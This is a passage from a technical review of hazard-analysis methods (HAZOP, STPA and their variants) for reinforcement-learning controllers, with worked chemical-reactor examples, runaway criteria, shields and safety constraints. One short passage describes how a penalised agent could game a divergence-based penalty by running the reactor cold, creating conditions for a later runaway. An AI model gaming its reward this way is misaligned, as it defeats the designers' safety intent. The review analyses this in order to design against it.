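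Some of the failures in strong wind may not be the agent's fault. If the 15 m/s limit applies to the drone's speed through the air, no controller could make headway against an 18 m/s wind. To account for this, Kang and colleagues give each failed test to a second, independently trained policy and count the failure only if that policy succeeds. This may undercount the agent's failures, because both policies might fail a test that a better one would pass.

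The drone tests changed either the wind or the obstacle, never both, although combined disturbances can be worse. In a related study of drone landing, *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) found that failure rates rose by up to 60% under combined disturbances when training had not prepared the agent for them.

### Feeding the hazards back into training

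If the tests show that the agent meets the safety requirements, the analysis ends. If not, the researchers change the training and repeat the analysis from the subtasks onwards.

They made two changes for the drone. One was a curriculum, a sequence of training stages that become gradually harder: after the original training, the agent flew 3 million steps at each wind level. The other was reward shaping, here an extra penalty for coming too close to obstacles. Their test score for this subtask shows how such a penalty can work:

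penalty = −5 × (0.25 − distance)/0.25

At 0.20 m from the tree the penalty is −1, and at 0.05 m it is −4.

*RL-STPA* omits the results of this retraining for lack of space, but the 2025 slides include one result, a rise in the success rate from 55% to 95% with wind in the curriculum. If each figure comes from 20 flights, successes rose from 11 to 19, which is unlikely to be luck. The slides do not show whether the drone now kept its distance from the tree, or how it coped with wind it had not trained in.

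Kang and colleagues provide broader evidence that this kind of loop can work. They retrained agents on the crashes that fuzzing had found, and with most methods the agents became more robust. The most varied sets of crashes helped most. The researchers also set aside 1,000 random test cases to check whether retraining had introduced new faults. The drone needs the same check, since training in strong wind might make it fly worse in calm air.

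### What a reactor would need

A neural policy can handle a reactor's continuously varying temperature and concentration, but *STPA-RL* requires every state–action pair to be labelled in advance. For the stirred tank in the worked example, dividing temperature into 1 K steps from 300 to 400 K and concentration into 0.01 mol/L steps from 0 to 1 mol/L gives about 10,000 states. With ten coolant settings, there are about 100,000 pairs, far too many to label by hand. The shield check from the worked example could label them automatically, but 1 K steps would be too coarse, because at 0.5 mol/L only half a degree separated recovery from runaway. *RL-STPA* avoids this labelling because it evaluates whole runs.

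Delay is a more serious problem for the door method, because in the door model the hazard immediately follows the unsafe command. In the stirred tank, the violation can come well after the mistake, when full cooling is already on. Analysts who looked only at the last step before the violation would blame full cooling, which was the right command. They would have to find the last moment when full cooling could still have prevented the violation and examine what the agent did then. On the styrene reactor, where the controller acts every few minutes and problems develop over hours, that moment could be dozens of steps earlier.

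Delay also affects how *RL-STPA* splits up a task. A batch reactor has phases such as filling, heating, reaction and cooling. But an agent that overcools the reactor during filling leaves unreacted material behind, and the runaway comes in a later phase. If each test starts from a normal state, as the drone starts at a fixed distance from the tree, neither phase looks dangerous. The tests for each phase should instead start from the states in which the agent left the previous phase, including bad ones. A continuous reactor at steady state has no such phases, so the analysts might split its operation into start-up, recovery from each HAZOP deviation, and shutdown.

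Neither study covers unsafe control actions that depend on duration. Chang, Kwon and Kwon found none for the doors. *RL-STPA* puts avoidance that is too weak in that category, but the STPA handbook would class it as a wrongly given command. An analysis of a reactor needs separate entries for cooling that is too weak and for strong cooling that stops before the reactant is used up. For a rule such as "open the water valve within X seconds of the catalyst valve", the agent's state must include a timer, or the reward will depend on something the agent can't observe.

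The disturbances would also need to change. Wind tests vary one number, whereas a coolant fault has a size, a starting time and a duration. Testing five levels of each takes 125 tests per deviation instead of five, and every run must last long enough for a delayed runaway to appear. The sensor tests should include a constant error, such as a thermometer that always reads 2 K low, because it does not average out over time as random noise partly does.

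Some of these tests are impossible for any policy to pass, such as a complete loss of coolant on a hot reactor. More training will not help, so the result should go to the engineers responsible for emergency cooling and pressure relief.

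## Hazard analyses that examine the training and inner parts of a learned controller

A bad command can result from design choices made long before the agent controlled anything. The reward may ignore a hazard, the simulations may include too few kinds of fault, or the agent's observation may lack a measurement it needs. A trained network is hard to interpret, but the reward function and training set-up are ordinary code, which a hazard team can examine much as it examines a valve. Three analyses do this, and two also look inside the network. None concerns a chemical plant, and the closest is an STPA of an insulin controller.

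### A HAZOP in three levels

*A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) adapts HAZOP to systems with learned parts and calls the method HILLS. Its test case is an underwater vehicle that finds a dock and parks in it. The vehicle uses a neural network called YOLO to detect objects in camera images, then plans its path from the detections. The wider project also used deep reinforcement learning to plan the vehicle's motion, but the paper leaves that out to save space, so the learned part it analyses only detects objects and does not control the vehicle.

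HILLS divides the system into three levels, each with its own nodes and worksheet.

| Level | Nodes | Example deviation | Consequence | Cause | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System | User, hardware, data transmission | No action | Erratic path | No data from the camera | Acoustic guidance as a second sensor |
| Development | Data collection, labelling, preprocessing, settings, deployment, localisation | Wrong label | Poor accuracy | People mislabel images | Check the labels |
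| Inside the network | Feature extraction, object detection | Wrong extraction | Network loses image information | Badly set pooling layer | Choose another type of pooling |

The analysts treat each layer as a node in networks of up to five layers. Larger networks would produce too many nodes, so the analysts group the layers into blocks by function, as they did with YOLO.

Some guidewords keep their names but change their meaning. LESS and MORE now refer to the amount of data, and PART OF means an incomplete structure, definition or setting. Five guidewords are new: WRONG, INVALID, INCOMPLETE, PERTURBED (an attacker has altered the data) and INCAPABLE (nobody can label part of the data). WRONG is a poor prompt because "wrong learning rate" leaves the team to work out what kind of error to look for, whereas MORE, LESS and LATE would each suggest one. INCOMPLETE also seems to repeat the new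 meaning of PART OF.

Qi and colleagues call problems on the two lower levels latent hazards, because something like a mislabelled image can't sink a vehicle by itself. They try to link these hazards to the others, in one case by matching guidewords. "No action" and "no localisation" share the guideword NO, so analysts should ask whether one causes the other. The researchers accept that this works only when the experts happen to choose identical guidewords. Their matching rule also treats the higher-level deviation as the likely cause, but elsewhere they trace system hazards to problems in development, which makes more sense.

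The other way is a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability for each link. The published fragment covers a few security threats and uses illustrative probabilities. Real ones would have to come from experts, although for a reactor, a simulator can measure some of them, such as how often an agent trained without coolant faults mishandles its first one.

A HILLS analysis starts at the system level and can stop there if the team has dealt with every hazard, on the assumption that higher-level remedies are easier. This suits a reactor well, because an independent high-temperature shutdown can work without anyone knowing which layer of the network was at fault.

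### DeepSTPA and the emergency brake

Three of the same researchers then contributed to *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 31 papers that combine STPA with learning, selected from 144 found by keyword. Eleven of the 31 concern autonomous road vehicles, and none concerns a chemical plant. Only two model the system's development as well as its operation, and none analyses the inner parts of a component. The search terms included "machine learning" but not "reinforcement learning", so the survey may have missed some studies of learned controllers.

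DeepSTPA, their extension of STPA, mainly changes the second step, the control structure. It adds the developer as a controller whose commands include the reward function, the simulated scenarios, the network design and the test plan. It also splits the network into layers so that an analyst can trace a bad braking signal to a particular layer.

The example is a car's automatic emergency brake run by a deep Q-network, which estimates the future reward of each possible action and normally picks the highest. The paper gives five unsafe control actions:

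- the developer writes an incomplete reward function
- the developer chooses a wrong training setting
- the braking agent does not send the correct signal
- a layer scans its input too coarsely and loses information
- the network's estimate of the best action's value differs from the true value.

An ordinary STPA would find the third item. Finding the others requires the larger control structure, but several are too vague to act on. For example, "Wrong training setting" has no context, although STPA requires one for every entry. The safety requirements are vague too. For the last item on the list, Qi and colleagues recommend more varied training data, a balance between trying new actions and using known ones, extra reward signals, and experience replay, in which the agent relearns from stored experience. These are standard advice for training such an agent, and their control structure already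 includes the store for experience replay. None is a specific requirement that an engineer could test on a car, such as "must start braking within a set number of seconds".

The researchers conclude that DeepSTPA is more effective than STPA, based on rating the two methods on six attributes. They rate DeepSTPA as identifying hazards and their causes "comprehensively" and STPA as doing so "partially", but they rate STPA as quicker and easier. These ratings are their own judgement and follow almost automatically from the method, since DeepSTPA's larger diagram contains more commands to analyse. The two methods were also applied to different systems. The STPA results came from an earlier paper on a basic brake with sensors, a controller and actuators, whereas DeepSTPA was applied to a particular learned agent. Nobody checked whether that agent had any of the listed faults.

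### An insulin controller

In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) carried out STPAs of three AI systems. One is an insulin controller under development in Canada for the artificial pancreas, a device that measures a diabetic's blood glucose and pumps in insulin. The controller would use reinforcement learning to adjust the dose to each person.

Dosing insulin is a lot like dosing a reactor. The effect is delayed, patients differ in ways the controller has to learn, and both too much and too little do harm. The pump can't remove insulin it has already delivered, just as a reactor's controller can't remove initiator it has already added.

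Rismani led the analysis with two reinforcement-learning researchers, one of whom developed insulin algorithms and had worked closely with physicians. They met monthly for eight months according to the paper, but every two weeks from February to August 2023 according to its supplement. They divided the work into three analyses.

| Analysis | Controllers | Commands | Example of an unsafe control action |
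|---|---|---|---|
| Device in operation | Agent, pump, glucose sensor | Set the dose, set its time, deliver it, measure glucose | Agent sets too large a dose |
| Design of the agent | Developer, with advice from a doctor | Write the reward, build the training environment, choose the inputs, tune, evaluate | Developer specifies the reward incorrectly |
| Patient care | Physician, caregiver, device | Prescribe, give care, deliver insulin | Physician prescribes the device to an unsuitable patient |

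In the first analysis, the agent controls how much insulin the pump delivers and when, and the sensor sends glucose readings back to the agent. The patient cannot communicate directly with the agent or the pump. The analysts found 17 unsafe control actions and seven loss scenarios. Some scenarios are mechanical, such as a damaged pump or a sensor that samples at the wrong rate. Others involve a badly designed reward or poor training.

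The second analysis examines those in more detail. A reward might favour quick drops in glucose over the patient's long-term health. The training environment might leave out some groups of patients, or the agent's inputs might omit an important physiological measurement. Badly tuned exploration could prevent training from converging, and the developer might evaluate the agent too early. Most of these problems have an obvious equivalent in reactor control, such as a reward for returning quickly to the target temperature regardless of what happens to the unreacted feed.

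Qi, Dong and colleagues argue that ordinary STPA cannot identify an incomplete reward as an unsafe control action. In the insulin study, ordinary STPA of the device alone still found the problem, because it listed the reward among the causes. Treating the developer as a controller mainly adds detail about what could be wrong with the reward.

The hazards are the weakest part of the analysis. They are defined as the device giving "a larger dose than needed at a given time", or a smaller one, whereas a proper STPA hazard would be a state such as the patient's blood glucose falling below some level. Because the dose itself is the hazard, "the agent sets too large a dose" nearly repeats it, and the analysis produces no measurable limit. The analysts also count measuring glucose as a command, though STPA normally treats a measurement as feedback. A faulty reading therefore appears both as an unsafe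 control action and as a cause, which makes the total of 17 hard to compare with other studies.

More surprisingly, none of the seven loss scenarios mentions the delay between a dose and its effect, although the paper by Basu and colleagues that Rismani and colleagues cite for the insulin system is about the delayed and prolonged effects of drugs. If insulin takes an hour to affect the readings and the agent acts every 15 minutes on the latest reading alone, it can give four doses after a meal before the first one has a visible effect. An agent that also observes its recent doses can learn to wait. The same goes for an agent that adds initiator to the styrene reactor, where the temperature can take hours to settle.

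Rismani and colleagues add a kind of loss scenario that traditional STPA rarely considers, in which someone retrains or updates the system, its behaviour changes, and the safeguards aren't adjusted to match. This is awkward for any method that recommends retraining, because the retrained agent is not quite the one the team analysed.

### Guidewords for a reactor agent

Britain's Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) already applies HAZOP guidewords to data. One revision of its guidance added the guideword INSUFFICIENT and a "Goldilocks" property, which means having neither too much data nor too little. The latest version, *Data Safety Guidance (Volume 2)* (2026), lists bias, poisoning (deliberate corruption) and omission as problems with training data. But Guiochet warns that no systematic method exists for adapting guidewords to a new field, so the result depends on the people who do it.

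The following table applies guidewords to an agent that controls the stirred tank from the worked example. It is an illustration, not the result of a hazard study.

| Part | Deviation | Possible cause | Effect | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | PART OF the state: temperature without concentration | No analyser on the tank | Agent cannot tell a nearly spent mixture from one about to run away | Same temperature, different concentrations |
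| Observation | LATE temperature reading | Slow thermometer | With a 12-second delay, agent sees 360 K when the runaway has reached 373 K | Delay the readings |
| Reward | NO penalty for overcooling | Designer included only the upper limit | Unreacted material builds up | Record the highest concentration |
| Reward | REVERSE: penalty falls as danger rises | Safety index counts low viscosity as safe | On the styrene reactor, agent gains by adding initiator | Calculate the reward in known dangerous states |
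| Training data | LESS variety in disturbances | Simulated heat-transfer surfaces are always clean | Agent overestimates its cooling | Reduce the heat transfer |
| Action | LESS cooling than in training | Simulated coolant reaches 280 K, real coolant only 285 K | At 360 K, the tank heats by 43 K a minute instead of 32 | Compare the limits with plant records |

The tank's equations provide a check on the training-data row. At 355 K and 0.5 mol/L, with the coolant at its 280 K minimum, a clean tank cools by about 13 K a minute. If dirt cuts the heat transfer by 20%, the same tank warms by about 18 K a minute and passes 390 K in about 25 seconds. An agent trained only on clean tanks would have learned that 355 K is safe, and more test runs on clean tanks would not reveal the error.

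### Do such tables find faults that testing misses?

The dirty-tank example gives a reason to think that hazard analysis can find problems that simulator tests miss. The tests omit whatever the simulator omits, and a guideword can prompt someone to notice the omission. But there is little evidence that this happens in practice. The underwater, braking and insulin studies list possible causes of failure but do not test whether those causes produced any. Rismani and colleagues argue plausibly that checking a medical alert system's accuracy would miss the harm done by a doctor who misreads the alerts, but they did not measure this. Senczyszyn and colleagues suggest that *RL-STPA* can reveal scenarios that standard evaluation may miss, but *RL-STPA* is itself a form of testing.

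A long list of hazards is weak evidence of a good analysis. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) used a language model to help with an STPA of an app that recommends hiking trails. The model produced 1,159 hazards in a few minutes for under $2, and merging similar ones left 50.

The best evidence comes from computer vision. In *CV-HAZOP*, Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues applied 17 guidewords to 52 parameters of a general vision system, such as the transparency of the air. The work took a year and produced 947 entries. The group then looked for these hazards in three public collections of test images for stereo vision, which judges depth from a pair of pictures. Many of the hazards were missing from all three, including the effects of interacting light sources.

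The group also measured how six stereo programs performed in the image areas where experts had marked a hazard. Overall, the programs made significantly more errors there than in randomly placed boxes of the same size, although for the newest program the difference could have been due to chance. This shows that the marked hazards matter. But experts could only mark hazards that were already in the test images, so the result doesn't show whether the missing ones matter, and experienced researchers might have marked the same difficult areas without a checklist. *Test data for dependable computer vision applications* (Zendel, 2023) uses the checklist to plan new test images that fill the gaps, which is probably the best use for a reactor table too.

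Researchers could make a more direct comparison on a simulated reactor. They could train agents with deliberate faults, such as a reward with no lower temperature limit or training runs with only clean tanks. One team would look for the faults using the guideword table, while another spent the same number of hours on ordinary tests. Counting the faults each team found would show whether the table was worth the time.

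## Reinforcement learning on simulated reactors with limits set by the researchers

Researchers who train controllers on simulated reactors usually choose the safety limits themselves and justify them in a sentence. *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Regularization for Safe Control of Critical Systems* (2024) limits the temperature and two concentrations in a stirred tank on the grounds that crossing any of them "can lead to tank failure or even explosions". A HAZOP team would ask which accident each limit is meant to prevent. Too high a temperature could burst the tank, but a concentration outside its range might only spoil the product.

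A limit set by the researchers can still have a sound basis. *Reinforcement Learning-based Control via Y-wise Affine Neural Networks (YANNs)* models its reactor on a real incident and sets the limit at 480 K, because a second reaction that releases a lot of heat becomes significant at that temperature. An engineer can follow that reasoning and dispute it. However, an agent that had started from a poor policy exceeded the limit in three of ten test episodes, despite the large penalty for doing so.

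### Detecting a runaway before the reactor is hot

A temperature limit alone does not account for how much unreacted material the tank holds, so reaction engineers have developed runaway criteria, formulas based on the reactor's state and how fast it is changing.

Under the Thomas and Bowes criterion, a reactor is in runaway when its temperature rises faster and faster, because each degree of heating makes the next one come sooner. In ordinary heating, the rise slows as the temperature nears its new value. The table shows the results of this test for four runs of the textbook tank from the worked example, with the coolant temperature held constant. The third column gives the acceleration of the temperature at the start of each run.

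| Starting state | Coolant | Acceleration | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 341 K, 1 mol/L | 290 K | −3 K/min² | No runaway |
| 342 K, 1 mol/L | 290 K | +24 K/min² | Runaway |
| 358.5 K, 0.5 mol/L | 280 K | +8 K/min² | Peaks near 366 K, then cools |
| 359 K, 0.5 mol/L | 280 K | +48 K/min² | Runaway |

The criterion classifies three of the four runs correctly and gives one false alarm, at 358.5 K, where the acceleration is small. A fixed limit between 341 and 342 K would do equally well on these runs, but it would also exclude the tank's normal operating temperature of 350 K.

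The divergence criterion asks instead whether runs that start from nearly the same state spread apart. It adds up how strongly each variable's rate of change responds to that same variable. For the textbook tank, with the coolant temperature fixed, this gives

div = −4.092 − k + 209.2kc × 8750/T²

and a positive value counts as a sign of runaway. At 0.5 mol/L the divergence turns positive at about 343 K, and at 1 mol/L at about 332 K. The criterion therefore becomes stricter when the tank holds more unreacted A, as it should.

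The divergence formula also classifies the tank's normal operating point, 350 K and 0.5 mol/L, as a runaway. This result is correct for the tank alone, because that point is unstable unless a controller keeps correcting it. The divergence becomes negative when the calculation includes a controller that lowers the coolant temperature by more than about 1.1 K for every kelvin the tank is above its target. But an agent penalized whenever the plain formula was positive would be penalized at its own target. It could avoid the penalty by running the tank at 320 K, where about 90% of the reactant stays unreacted, which creates the conditions for a later runaway.

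The criterion for thermal runaway has to suit the reactor. In a thesis, Kummer, a researcher at the University of Pannonia in Hungary, used the common criteria to constrain the feed of a fed-batch reactor and ranked them by how cautious they were. Being too cautious reduces the amount of product, so he based the ranking on how much of the reactant was converted and how much of that became the wanted product. In *Genetic programming-based development of thermal runaway criteria*, Kummer, Varga and Abonyi (2019) used a computer to search for new formulas by varying and selecting old ones. According to the thesis, the new criteria performed best of all those tested on stirred tanks.

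### From a predictive controller to a reward

Kummer, Varga and Nagy (2019) built a runaway criterion into model predictive control in *Semi-batch reactor control with NMPC avoiding thermal runaway*. In a semi-batch reactor, one reactant is in the tank from the start and the controller feeds in the other. The danger is that unreacted material builds up, as it also does when the reactor is overcooled. The controller uses a nonlinear model to choose a feed rate that avoids this.

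The controller also has to predict far enough ahead. Kummer and colleagues chose the prediction horizon using the process safety time, which is the time between a failure and the accident if nothing intervenes. For the textbook tank, a complete loss of cooling during normal operation takes the temperature past 390 K in about 9 seconds. At the moment of failure, a controller that predicted only 6 seconds ahead would forecast about 366 K and detect no violation.

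The researchers tested the predictive controller and a simple PID controller in two modes of operation. In one, they preheated the tank to keep reagent from accumulating, and in the other only the reaction warmed it. They compared safety, batch time and energy use, and concluded that runaway criteria can help to run semi-batch reactors more intensively.

In STPA terms, the criterion covers the unsafe control action "the controller keeps feeding reagent while unreacted reagent accumulates". It gives less protection if the cooling fails after the reagent has been added, since stopping the feed does not remove what is already in the tank.

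Kühl, Diehl and colleagues (2007), in *Robust NMPC for a Benchmark Fed-Batch Reactor with Runaway Conditions*, designed a predictive controller for exactly that deviation, which a HAZOP would call NO cooling. Its purpose is to prevent a runaway even if all cooling fails. A simple version of the requirement, using the numbers of the textbook tank, is

T + 209.2c ≤ 390

because each mol/L of unreacted A can heat the mixture by 209.2 K. The textbook tank fails badly. At 350 K and 0.5 mol/L, the left-hand side is about 455 K, and to pass at that temperature the tank could hold no more than 0.19 mol/L. A fed-batch reactor can meet such a condition if the controller feeds slowly enough that little reactant is ever waiting to react. No HAZOP is needed to write this constraint down, but it is the rare limit that corresponds to a single guideword.

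Fricz, Kummer and four colleagues used runaway criteria in reinforcement learning in *Reactor runaway aware RL Agents for safe reactor operation* (2026). Kummer outlines the idea in a set of slides, *Self-learning Agents in Process and Systems Engineering*. A criterion detects a runaway, which is a sudden rise in temperature, and the agent receives a penalty for unsafe behaviour. The slides mention no hazard study and list a laboratory pilot plant as future work. The text of the slide titled "How much do I penalise my agent for behaving unsafely?" gives no number.

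The size of the penalty needed depends partly on how often the criterion is triggered. In the worked example, running hot earned 5 extra units of reward and caused a runaway in 0.2% of episodes, so the penalty had to exceed 2,500. If a criterion is triggered in 4% of episodes, and one in twenty of those goes on to a runaway, the penalty has to exceed only 5/0.04 = 125. The agent also tends to encounter the penalty sooner, because the chance of 100 episodes without one drops from 82% to about 2%. The drawback is that nineteen out of twenty penalties are for excursions that would have ended harmlessly, so the agent will probably run the reactor cooler than necessary.

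A criterion based on acceleration shouldn't replace the temperature limit altogether. If the penalty depends only on how fast the temperature rise accelerates, an agent could heat the reactor from 350 to 390 K in eight minutes, at a steady 5 K a minute, without being penalized.

During training, the simulator can calculate the acceleration exactly from the equations, but a shield on a real plant has to estimate it from thermometer readings. If each reading has a random error of 0.1 K and readings are taken every 6 seconds, the estimate is typically wrong by about 24 K/min², which is as large as the value that identified the runaway at 342 K. Averaging more readings reduces the error but delays the warning.

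A penalty on a runaway criterion would cover any deviation that makes the reactor heat faster, such as LESS cooling or MORE reagent, provided that the training simulations include it. It would not cover NO mixing, because a perfectly mixed model has no hot spots. It would also not cover any reaction missing from the model, because the penalty acts only during training. A shield that measured the acceleration of heating on the plant might detect such a reaction.

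### Learning from recorded runs of a polymerisation reactor

Durkin and colleagues at Imperial College London and Shell prefer offline learning (training on recorded data) to training on a simulator, because detailed simulators are expensive and slow and never exactly match the plant. For this study, however, they generated the data with a simulator.

The reactor is a 1,000-litre stirred tank based on the polymerisation of vinyl acetate in benzene. Each hour it receives 100 kg of monomer and 80 kg of solvent, so its contents take about five and a half hours to pass through. Every half hour, the agent changes the initiator feed and the coolant temperature. It receives noisy measurements of the temperature and the concentrations of monomer and polymer, but cannot observe how much initiator is in the tank.

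The agent has to manage three changes:

- start-up, from no polymer to 100 kg/m³ at 350 K
- a grade change "down", to 90 kg/m³ at 355 K
- the reverse change "up", back to 100 kg/m³ at 350 K.

For each scenario, the researchers recorded 100 runs of 100 hours under ordinary proportional-integral (PI) controllers, with settings drawn at random from a tenfold range. Runs with cautious settings never reached the target in that time, while aggressive settings could cause a runaway in the first two scenarios. Durkin and colleagues put the threshold for a runaway at about 365 K, depending on how much monomer and initiator are present. A good agent would pick out the best parts of these runs.

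They trained two agents on the recordings. Behaviour cloning imitates the recorded actions, good and bad. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) also learns which actions led to high rewards, but evaluates only actions that appear in the data. This restriction matters because an agent trained offline can easily overrate an action missing from the data, and it cannot test the action and correct the error.

Both agents were then retested with a correction applied to every action. In the table, 0 is the score of the worst PI run in each scenario and 100 is the score of the best.

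| Scenario | PI controllers, average | Behaviour cloning | Behaviour cloning, corrected | IQL | IQL, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | 39.4 | 41.2 | 66.2 | 98.6 | 96.7 |
| Grade down | 52.6 | 72.6 | 80.8 | 89.0 | 90.4 |
| Grade up | 41.4 | 4.7 | 66.9 | 88.4 | 88.9 |
| Mean | 44.5 | 39.5 | 71.3 | 92.0 | 92.3 |

IQL is clearly the best method, but most of its success does not come from the correction. It scored far above the average of the controllers it learned from, though a single well-tuned PI controller would be harder to beat than a random collection of controllers.

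The correction greatly improves the weak agent, whose score in the grade-up scenario rose from 4.7 to 66.9. Zero on this scale is just the worst run in the data, so the 14-fold increase that Durkin and colleagues report means little as a ratio. The correction hardly changed IQL's average scores, but it raised the lowest start-up score from 72.7 to 81.1, and a better worst case may be worth a slightly lower average.

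### A correction that reduces error, not danger

The correction relies on a second neural network that predicts a cost for each action in the current state. The method calculates how the predicted cost would change if the action changed a little, then moves the action in the direction that lowers it:

new action = old action − η × slope of the predicted cost

where η sets the size of the step. An ordinary network can have a bumpy cost surface on which "downhill" leads into a minor dip. Durkin and colleagues therefore use a network whose structure makes the cost convex in the action, which means that the surface is shaped like a bowl.

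Forcing the surface to be convex made the predictions worse, with a mean error of 2.20 compared with 0.47 for an ordinary network. The convex network still gave better control in the grade-up scenario. The correction uses only the surface's slope, and the ordinary network's slopes were mostly small. For the coolant, the two networks often gave corrections in opposite directions, with the convex network's correction being toward colder coolant.

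Durkin and colleagues describe this as a safety layer, but the cost contains no safety limit. It is the error in polymer concentration, in kg/m³, plus the error in temperature, in kelvin:

cost = |polymer error| + |temperature error|

In the grade change to 90 kg/m³ and 355 K, the reactor starts at 100 kg/m³ and 350 K, so the cost is 10 + 5 = 15. If it reaches 90 kg/m³ but overheats to 365 K, roughly where a runaway begins, the cost is 0 + 10 = 10. The correction would therefore rate the edge of a runaway as better than the safe starting point. It also treats 10 K too hot and 10 K too cold as equally bad. Durkin and colleagues note that such a cost could include absolute limits, and adding one for temperature would be the obvious first change.

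The reward includes a penalty of 1,000 for a runaway, but the paper is inconsistent about when it applies. In the text, it applies when the reactor drops below −50 °C, which cannot be a runaway. In the equation, it applies when the temperature error is below −50, which makes sense if the error is the target minus the actual temperature. With a target of 350 K, the penalty then applies above 400 K.

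This penalty comes late. The published constants and the molar mass of vinyl acetate imply that the reaction would produce about 5.8 kW of heat at the 350 K grade. Above roughly 377 K, it would produce heat faster than the strongest available cooling could remove it, even if the coolant could drop to its 300 K minimum at once. An agent can still learn from a late penalty, because its value estimates propagate the penalty back to earlier states. But an offline agent can do so only if its recordings include runs hot enough to incur the penalty.

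Durkin and colleagues also measure success by reward rather than by the number of dangerous runs. They do report that the corrected imitation agent stayed within safe bounds throughout the grade-up runs. But the grade-up change lowers the temperature, so by their account it carries less risk of a runaway than the other two changes.

They mention no hazard study, and a HAZOP of the reactor would soon raise deviations that are missing from the recordings. The recorded runs vary the settings of the PI controllers but not the condition of the plant, so an agent trained on them has not been trained on LESS cooling. NO cooling would be worse, because at the 350 K grade about 450 kg/m³ of monomer is still unreacted, and its reaction could in principle heat the mixture by about 260 K.

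The correction would help with ordinary deviations from the target, such as a temperature a few degrees too high. It would not address the unsafe control action "the agent adds initiator when the tank already holds too much". With the published constants, nearly all the initiator leaves with the outflow rather than breaking down. If the agent stopped the feed, the amount in the tank would take almost four hours to halve. The agent observes its current feed rate but not how much initiator is in the tank, so two states with the same observations can differ in how close they are to a runaway.

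### Stability constraints and tuned recipes

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Lyapunov-Based Constraints for Control of an Unstable Reactor* (Neto, Capron and colleagues, 2025) bases its constraints on control theory instead of a temperature limit. A Lyapunov function gives every state a positive number that falls as the process approaches its target, much as a ball loses height as it rolls to the bottom of a bowl. Engineers can show that a controlled process is stable by finding such a function for it.

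Finding a Lyapunov function is difficult, so Neto and colleagues define one as L = −V, where V is the agent's learned estimate of the future reward from each state. When rewards are negative, L is the expected future penalty. The constraints require L to be positive and not to rise over time. A similar pair of constraints applies to the agent's estimate for each combination of state and action.

A short calculation shows what this adds. For a process without randomness, the expected cost is the cost of the current step plus the discounted cost from the next state:

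L = cost now + γL′

So L′ is no larger than L only if the current cost is at least (1 − γ)L. If γ is 0.99 and L is 100, the current step must cost at least 1. The constraint therefore works against policies that delay large errors. When unreacted material builds up in a reactor, the error is small now and large later, so L rises and the policy breaks the constraint. This works only if the agent's estimates already include the coming runaway, which usually means that one has occurred during training.

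Neto and colleagues added the constraints to four common algorithms. All four earned higher rewards, overshot less and behaved more consistently than their ordinary versions. These results show better control, but they do not show that the reactor stays below a particular temperature, because L can fall steadily while a reactor passes through 390 K on its way back to the target. A learned L is also not a proof, since it may satisfy the conditions in the states the agent visited and violate them in others.

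Another way to restrict the agent is to have it tune an operating recipe, described earlier as a readable alternative to a neural policy. The agent can then adjust only the numbers in a procedure that people wrote. On the simulated batch polymerisation reactor, this approach needed much less data than ordinary reinforcement learning and handled constraints better, but it offers no mathematical guarantee.

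An invented recipe shows why this method suits a HAZOP. The controller heats the tank to 355 K, feeds monomer at a set rate, cuts the feed if the temperature passes a threshold, and holds the temperature for a set time before cooling. The agent chooses the feed rate, the threshold and the holding time. A hazard team could apply guidewords to each step. For example, feeding EARLY would put monomer into a tank too cold for it to react, and holding the temperature too briefly would leave unreacted monomer behind. The team could then set a permitted range for each number, and the tuning would always stay within it. The researchers on the polymerisation reactor set the limits themselves, but this method would need less change than any other here to accept limits from a hazard study.

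### What two earlier methods guarantee

*Constrained Q-Learning for Batch Process Optimization*, by Pan, Petsagkourakis and colleagues, presents constrained Q-learning, a method from about 2020 for training a controller to respect constraints. The method learns the value of each action and separately tracks how close the action comes to breaking a limit. It also tightens the limit by a margin called a backoff. With a limit of 390 K and a backoff of 6 K, for example, the agent must plan to stay below 384 K. The designer adjusts the backoff until enough simulated runs stay below the real limit.

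The aim is to keep a whole run within all its limits with high probability, which is stricter than requiring a high probability at each time step separately. It takes 299 simulated runs without a violation to conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of runs break a limit. The conclusion applies only to the disturbances that were simulated.

Control invariant sets offer a stronger guarantee but require a stronger assumption. Once the process is inside such a set, the right actions can always keep it there. If the whole set lies within the safety limits, a controller that always picks those actions never breaks the limits. In 2023, Bo and colleagues applied this to a cooled stirred tank with a single heat-releasing reaction, where the temperature and concentration had to stay within stated physical limits at all times. They use the set in training, and in operation they also check the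 agent's actions and correct any that would take the process outside the set.

This guarantee always holds if the model is right or its errors stay within the bounds the designer allowed for, whereas the backoff's holds only with a certain probability. The researchers still set the limits, so the method can prove that a reactor stays within a range without showing that the range is safe.

| Method | Deviation or unsafe control action it would cover | What it would leave out |
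|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov constraints | Controller responds too weakly as the reactor drifts from its target | Loss of coolant, when no action can make L fall; an unsafe target |
| Tuned recipe | Feed starts too early; holding period ends too soon | Faults for which the recipe has no step, such as a jammed valve |
| Constrained Q-learning | MORE temperature, under the disturbances simulated | Disturbances nobody simulated; quantities without a limit |
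| Control invariant set | Controller delays cooling until recovery is impossible | LESS heat transfer, or warmer coolant, than the model allows for |

More recent work tries to rely less on a correct model. TU Dortmund's *New Publication in Computers & Chemical Engineering* describes a shield by Hilde Gerold, published in March 2026. The shield uses predictive control to keep learned controllers safe under uncertainty, and it adapts as it runs. A robust shield of this type has to allow for a range of possible plants, and someone must decide how wide that range is.

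A HAZOP could help with that decision. The team might record dirt on the heat-transfer surface as a cause of LESS cooling, and find from maintenance records that the dirt reduces heat transfer by up to 20% between cleanings. On the textbook tank, a 20% loss would lower the temperature of no return from 356.7 K to about 352.3 K, only about 2 K above the normal operating temperature. A designer who assumed a clean surface would set the shield's threshold too high.

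## What HAZOP and STPA found on a real fertiliser plant

A shield or penalty can't cover a hazard that the hazard analysis missed, and a team can't tell from its own worksheets what it has missed. At one fertiliser plant, which had no learned controller, a fire exposed a hazard that the HAZOP team had missed when it analysed the design before start-up. An STPA team that did not know about the fire then analysed the same system. Jamal and colleagues published the comparison in 2022. Leveson, who created STPA, describes it in her 2026 paper as the most scientific and useful comparison of STPA with HAZOP.

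### The plant and the fire

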